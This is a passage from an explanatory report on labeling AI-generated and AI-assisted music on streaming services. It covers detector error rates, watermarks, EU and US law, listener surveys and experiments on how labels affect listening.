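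A flag's reliability also depends on where the track came from. A detector that catches every generated track and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90,000 of those 180,000 uploads correctly and 900 wrongly, so about 99% of its flags would be right. If an independent record company had 3,000 tracks, three of them generated, the same detector would flag those three and about 30 human recordings, so roughly nine in ten flags would be wrong. Automatic labels therefore make much more sense for bulk uploads than for an established catalogue.

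Mistakes also do more harm as the penalties grow. If a recording is only mislabeled, people can still listen to it while the artist disputes the label, but under TIDAL's new policy the recording may become unavailable.

Anthony proposes having trained people review what the software flags before anyone acts on it, which seems right for artists whom a wrong decision could harm. Australia's chart rules offer a version of this. Artists can challenge an exclusion and provide evidence that the recording meets the rules, according to DW. Project files and early takes would be useful evidence, so even musicians who never use AI have a reason to keep them.

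### Whether software can choose between the labels

Deezer and TIDAL set out to detect fully generated tracks. The July labels require a different check, because a single generated part can put a recording in either category. The next table gives a reasoned guess at what software could contribute for several versions of the invented song. "Testing the parts" means checking the vocals and instruments separately after stem separation.

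| What is generated | A detector for fully generated tracks | Testing the parts | Label it would fall under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Should find it | Generated sound in every part | AI-Generated |
| The lead vocal | May miss it | Generated sound in the vocals | AI-Generated |
| The choir | Will probably miss it | Generated sound in the vocals | AI-Assisted |
| The guitar | May miss it | Generated sound in the instruments | AI-Generated |
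| The timbre of the singer's voice | May miss it | Generated sound in the vocals | Unclear |
| The words and tune only | Nothing to find | Nothing to find | None |

The test could give the same result for a generated lead, a generated choir and a converted voice (the second, third and fifth rows), because separation software commonly puts all the voices into one vocal stem. The July wording puts a generated lead under AI-Generated and a generated choir under AI-Assisted, but doesn't settle how to label a converted voice. More advanced software might separate the lead from the choir, but it could not determine from a converted voice how faithfully the model had followed a human performance.

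A generative separation tool could also add generated sound to the vocal even if the original recording had none. A service would have to be sure that any generated sound it detected was in the original recording and had not been added during separation.

Testing the parts separately is still worthwhile. Anthony's institute analyses three stems for each track and sends doubtful ones to an analyst. If an artist declared that a recording contained no AI and the vocals scored very high, a service would have good reason to question the declaration. Detection is well suited to catching such a contradiction, but not to deciding whether a guitar part is "primary", which depends on the arrangement and would be difficult even for a person with the whole project file open.

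A service that adopted the July labels could therefore take the label from the metadata, run a detector as a check and have a person review serious conflicts. This would catch many undeclared "AI-Generated" recordings. It would rarely catch someone who chose "AI-Assisted" when "AI-Generated" was correct, because a detector should find some AI in either case.

### Marks at the source and European law

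AI companies can make detection easier by marking their own output. In August, Suno said it would use watermarks and fingerprints. A watermark is a signal hidden in the audio that suitable software can read but people can't hear. A fingerprint is a compact description of the audio that the company stores in a database so it can recognise the track later. Engadget's *Suno is adding audio watermarks so AI-generated songs are more easily identifiable* reports that Suno also planned to limit downloads to prevent mass distribution, but that details of the labeling were vague.

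A watermark from Suno would be stronger evidence than a detector's score, because it comes from the company that generated the sound. A similar watermark from Udio, which generated "BBL Drizzy", could have helped Metro Boomin, who didn't know that the singer he sampled was artificial. But each company's watermark covers only what its own software produced. If a producer used Suno for a choir, a surviving watermark would show that the song contains Suno audio, but someone would still have to work out that it was the choir. A watermark check would also miss tracks from generators that don't add one, and altering audio can damage a watermark.

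The transparency rules of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, require providers of generative AI to put machine-readable markers in the content their systems produce. Services already on the market, including Suno, had until 2 December to comply. Music Business Worldwide notes that these markers could, in theory, let record companies and distributors spot AI tracks before tagging them for Apple.

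The duty falls on the company that provides the AI, so it is useful when an artist might not disclose the use of AI. The Act exempts AI that only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user put in. This exemption resembles the view that cleaning up an old tape needs no label, but the two tests are separate, and a producer could pass one and fail the other. The Act also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with a lighter duty for evidently artistic work. This requirement could matter when listeners mistake an AI voice for a real singer's, a problem the July labels don't cover.

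None of these duties distinguishes AI-Generated from AI-Assisted recordings. A marker shows where some audio came from, while the July labels depend on the role that audio plays in the finished song. The EU also has a code of practice to help companies comply. It covers pictures, video and text as well as music, and a test based on lead vocals and key instruments would make no sense for most of those. A phrase such as "AI-assisted" may therefore not mean the same thing in the code as on the white tile. IFPI and its partners say their labels support compliance with "evolving requirements across jurisdictions", but they don't say that a correctly labeled track complies with the law.

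Other parts of the Act require developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Venable points out that a streaming service can't learn from such a summary how a particular track was made.

### The American bill

In the United States, Senators Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Mark Warner introduced the AI Labeling Act of 2026 on 25 June, two weeks before the record industry announced its labels. According to Youbeat, the bill would place duties on generative AI providers and large platforms. Providers would have to show people that content is AI-generated, and embed data that lets software identify the system and the time of creation. Platforms with 10 million or more US users a month, or annual revenue above $1.5 billion, would have to flag such content and leave the disclosures in place.

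The second duty would address cases where a generator marks a file correctly but listeners learn nothing because the streaming service discards the mark or never displays it. The largest streaming services would probably meet the size threshold and so be bound by it.

The bill would be awkward to apply to a song with one AI-generated choir. The choir is AI-generated content, but the recording is mostly human-made, so a visible "AI-generated" notice on the whole track would contradict the white tile. Lawmakers or regulators would have to say whether the notice applies to the part or to the whole recording.

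For now, the voluntary labels don't depend on the answer. The bill's sponsors had only introduced it when Youbeat described it in July, and it imposes no duties unless it becomes law. If both houses haven't passed it when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

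## What listeners make of AI labels

In a large survey, four in five people wanted AI music labeled, and hardly any could reliably recognize it by ear. Labels also change how people hear music. In several experiments, listeners engaged less with a recording when they believed AI had made it, even if a person had composed it. These experiments compared AI music with human music, so they provide little evidence of how listeners would respond to the "AI-Assisted" label.

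### The Deezer and Ipsos survey

In October 2025 the research company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online for Deezer, in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Participants first listened to three tracks, two of them fully AI-generated, and tried to identify which were which. Wendel reports that 97% failed. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three tracks were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

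O'Brien pointed out in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that people passed only if they classified all three tracks correctly. Someone who got two right counted as unable to tell the difference. There are eight ways to answer "AI" or "human" three times, and only one is completely right, so one person in eight (12.5%) would pass by guessing. That would be 1,125 of the 9,000 people tested, but only about 270 passed.

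The next table shows how strict this rule is, assuming that a listener is equally likely to judge each track correctly and that the three answers are independent.

| Chance of judging one track correctly | Chance of passing | Expected passes out of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 3% | About 270 |
| 50% (guessing) | 12.5% | 1,125 |
| 70% | 34% | About 3,090 |
| 90% | 73% | About 6,560 |

Participants had to judge all three tracks correctly to pass. A listener who is right about each track 70% of the time would still fail two times out of three, so "97% couldn't tell" exaggerates how bad people are at recognizing AI music. That rule can't explain why participants did worse than guessing, but one misleading track could. If people guessed on two tracks and only 12% judged the third correctly, 3% would pass.

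O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people. One person got all three right, and 43% of all answers were correct. Several said one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and answered that it was real.

*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) is a better guide because it used many more songs. In its test, people heard a generated song and a human one and had to say which was which. With randomly chosen pairs, they did no better than guessing. Scientific American reports that they were right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and that the generated songs came from a Reddit board where people post music they made with Suno.

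Listeners who can't hear the difference need someone to tell them, and in the 2025 survey, 80% agreed that fully generated music should be clearly labeled. That figure may overstate demand, because agreeing takes no effort and respondents had just taken a test that nearly all of them failed. Deezer also benefits from the result, since it promotes its own AI labels.

Answers about behavior are harder to interpret. Among people who use streaming services, 66% said they would listen to fully generated music at least once out of curiosity, and 40% said they would skip it without listening. The two figures add up to 106%, so at least 6% gave both answers.

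The second edition, published in November 2026, also covered AI-assisted music. Wendel reports that 80% wanted labels on both AI-assisted and fully generated music. In France, slightly more people wanted them on AI-assisted music (90%) than on fully generated music (88%). This supports having a second label, because people evidently want disclosure even when a human has contributed.

### The same music with different labels

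People answering surveys predict their own reactions, but researchers can measure those reactions in experiments by playing everyone the same audio and changing only what they are told about it.

In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) played eight short piano clips to 300 American adults. Four were by Beethoven, Mozart, Ravel and Ketelbey, and the music software AIVA composed the other four using those pieces as models. The screen showed either "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI" during each clip, and the label was false half the time. After each clip, participants said whether they had imagined a story while listening and rated how engaging it was on a six-point scale.

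Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the clips labeled "Human" and 50% of those labeled "AI". Average engagement was 3.42 for "Human" and 3.23 for "AI", a small gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Whether a person or AI had actually composed the music made no reliable difference, so a false "AI" label tended to reduce engagement with music that a person had written. The Beethoven and Ravel clips were exceptions on the engagement measure.

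If a detector's mistake leads a service to label a pianist's recording as AI-generated, it can embarrass the pianist, and some listeners may also get less out of the music. If the service instead fails to label an AI-generated recording, whoever made the recording benefits, since listeners found AIVA's pieces more engaging when they thought a person had composed them.

The label in this experiment described the composer, whereas the July labels don't take composition into account. An experiment by Ansani and colleagues is closer to the July scheme because it concerned the performer. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) includes it in a review of 18 listener studies. Ansani's team showed 120 people classical piano performances with identical audio, attributed either to a human pianist or to an autonomous AI piano. People liked the supposed AI performances less,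 found them less engaging and rated their quality lower, but how stirred up they felt hardly differed.

Other experiments found no such penalty. Chia and colleagues played eight AI-generated pop songs to 64 people, randomly labeling four as human and four as AI. According to PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias*, each song was a 30-second excerpt from the chorus and had an invented composer, such as "Victoria Moore" or "TuneSoft". He and Sun report that most ratings did not differ, and that the songs labeled AI scored higher on positive emotion. A sample of 64 could easily miss an effect as small as the one Wu and Holmes measured, but it would probably have revealed a strong dislike of AI pop.

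Genre may explain some of the disagreement. In five experiments with between 136 and 399 participants each, Shank and colleagues found a clearer penalty for classical music than for electronic music, where listeners already expect machines. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement found no penalty in an experiment with electronic dance music, reported in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026). When they added pop and compared generated songs with human ones, listeners preferred the generated songs. But disclosure reduced how much listeners wanted to hear those songs again and how much they would pay, mainly among pop listeners. This seems to conflict with Chia's result, perhaps partly because such experiments use few songs.

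If these patterns hold outside the laboratory, the AI-Generated label would harm a dance producer less than a ballad singer. It would presumably harm Xania Monet's songs, which are presented as one woman's life, more than "I Run".

### Before and after pressing play

In most of these experiments, participants had to listen to the recordings. On a streaming service, listeners would see the label beside the title and could choose not to play the track.

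University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) reports that 88% of consumers in research by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe preferred human-made music in the abstract. After up to 60 seconds of listening, people rated an AI-generated song as highly as the same song with a "human-made" label, but they were 15–25% less willing to endorse it, for example by sharing it. Poe's explanation is that people like AI music but "don't want to be seen liking it".

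A label may therefore hurt a recording mainly before people listen, when they choose what to play, and afterwards, when they decide whether to recommend it. The experiments that measured only enjoyment would miss both effects.

Services can also let people avoid labeled music. Deezer planned to introduce a filter in December that removes fully generated songs from search results. Terroy (2026), in *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*, reports that the filter won't apply to AI-assisted tracks because they are harder to detect. A service that displayed both July labels could filter on either, so an artist who used one generated harmony would have good reason to worry that a filter for all AI music would hide their song.

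### Whether AI-Assisted would inform or deter

None of the 18 studies in He and Sun's review appears to have played people identical audio with a label like "AI-assisted". The closest evidence on music comes from studies that asked listeners to identify who made it. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 short melodies to 71 people with musical training and asked whether a human, an AI or both had composed each one. Their answers were only very weakly related to the truth. In one of the reviewed studies, with 57 participants, tracks that humans and AI had made together were particularly hard to identify. An accurate AI-Assisted label would therefore tell listeners something they can't work out by ear.

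Research on news gives some idea of how listeners might react to the labels. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Readers thought headlines labeled "AI-generated" were less accurate, and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The researchers traced this to readers' assumption that AI had done all the writing without human supervision.

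Not all of this applies to music. Readers may reasonably worry that unsupervised software got the facts in a headline wrong, but that worry doesn't apply to a generated choir. Headlines also have no equivalent of a lead singer, whose presence might reassure people. But listeners could easily make the same assumption of full automation. TechRadar's *Apple Music is flagging AI slop before Spotify has even started* predicted that most listeners who saw Apple's tags would assume a whole song was AI-generated, even if only a tiny part was, and skip it. This is one journalist's guess, but the headline experiments make it a reasonable one.

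The word "assisted" should help, since it implies that a person was involved, but listeners' reactions probably depend on what they think the AI did. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 54% found it unacceptable for their favorite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% found it acceptable for the artist to use AI to produce, mix or master. These examples don't match the "AI-Assisted" label well, however, and the published results don't cover generated strings or choirs.

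The AI-Assisted label would probably inform people who know its definition, since they would learn that a human performed the lead vocal, but it would probably put off many of those who see only the letters "ai". The industry could test this by playing "U My Everything" to several hundred people, split into groups that see the white tile, the black tile, no tile, or a line reading "AI-generated soul sample", and asking each group who they think is performing.

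### Capital and lowercase letters

The icons make this problem worse. A listener who sees only one tile has nothing to compare it with. The color is easier to notice than the letter case, but neither has an obvious meaning. In an app with a dark background, the white "AI-Assisted" tile might stand out more than the black "AI-Generated" one, giving the milder label more emphasis.

"AI" and "ai" also sound the same when read aloud. Screen readers for blind people could pronounce them identically unless the app supplied the full names. IFPI wants the labels to work worldwide, but Japanese has no capital letters, and the usual abbreviation in French and Portuguese is "IA". Deezer's survey included Japan, France and Brazil.

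Writing out "AI-Assisted" would solve most of this, though it would take slightly more space. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* mentions a more ambitious design, the music supervisor Frederic Schindler's proposed "Music Facts" panel. It is modeled on nutrition labels and includes "AI Generated" as one of four compulsory categories of origin, but few people would read a whole panel while choosing a song.

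### What people assume about unlabeled music

Labels on some tracks may also change what people think of unlabeled tracks. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when they put warnings on some false news headlines, readers became more likely to believe headlines without a warning, apparently because they assumed that someone had checked those too.

There seems to be no equivalent experiment on music. The nearest is *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), which compared ratings from three groups. Average liking was almost the same with an AI label (2.87) as with no label (2.89), and higher when the label described the music as a soundtrack (3.15). But each group rated music under only one of these conditions, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when labeled and unlabeled tracks appear in the same playlist.

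Listeners who see no label still form an opinion about who made the music, and it can be badly wrong. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) reports on 152 people in three groups, one of which had no labels. In that group, 80% thought the calm human piece was by AI, and 77% thought the calm AI piece was by a person. Of those who preferred the AI piece, 94% thought a person had composed it. They may have liked it because they thought it was human, or the reverse.

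Many listeners already assume that unlabeled music is made by people. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users didn't think they had any fully generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's data on people who move to it from other services suggests that many of them do have some.

If the labels worked reasonably well, listeners would be right to trust somewhat more that an unlabeled track is human-made. Suppose 300 of a service's 1,000 new tracks are AI-generated and 200 of those carry the label. Before labeling, a random track had a 70% chance of being human-made. Afterwards, 700 of the 800 unlabeled tracks are human-made, or 87.5%. Listeners still couldn't be certain about an unlabeled track, because one in eight would be AI-generated. If only 30 of the 300 carried the label, the figure would rise to just 72%, and listeners would have almost no reason to trust unlabeled tracks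 more than before.

A service could reduce this risk by also marking tracks whose makers have declared that they used no generative AI. The July scheme has no such mark.

### The comparison with "explicit"

Supporters of the labels often compare them to the warning on songs with explicit lyrics. In the June editorial calling for AI labels, Tim Ingham wrote that Spotify and Apple already put a standard "explicit" marker on tracks, and that there was no reason "AI Content" couldn't be "similarly obvious", according to Music Business Worldwide.

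The Parental Advisory logo is an encouraging precedent in one respect, because it shows that a voluntary label can become familiar and last for decades. In 1985 a campaign group, the Parents Music Resource Center, demanded warnings on records, and the US Senate held a hearing. The RIAA agreed that year to a voluntary system and introduced the standard logo in 1990. Record companies decide for themselves which releases need it.

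But the companies adopted it under political pressure, and several states were considering compulsory labels when the standard logo appeared. The companies also controlled most of the records sold in shops, so an agreement among them covered most of the market. Today anyone can upload a track through a distributor, and an anonymous uploader with thousands of generated songs has made no agreement with the RIAA. For the AI labels, distributors and streaming services would have to take on the role the record companies had then.

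The explicit label could also reduce sales. Walmart refused to stock albums that carried it, and record companies responded by releasing edited versions. An artist can similarly avoid an AI label by replacing a generated choir with a human one, but leaving the generated choir undeclared is much cheaper and hard to discover.

Anyone can check an explicit-content label by listening. If a record company leaves it off a song full of swearing, a parent can point to the exact line, though people may disagree about whether a particular word needs a warning. Listening may not settle whether an AI label is right. Two recordings can sound alike but need different labels because a choir sang on one and software generated the choir on the other. A fan who suspects that the second choir is generated can't prove it by playing the song to someone else, since any proof would be in the producer's project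 file.
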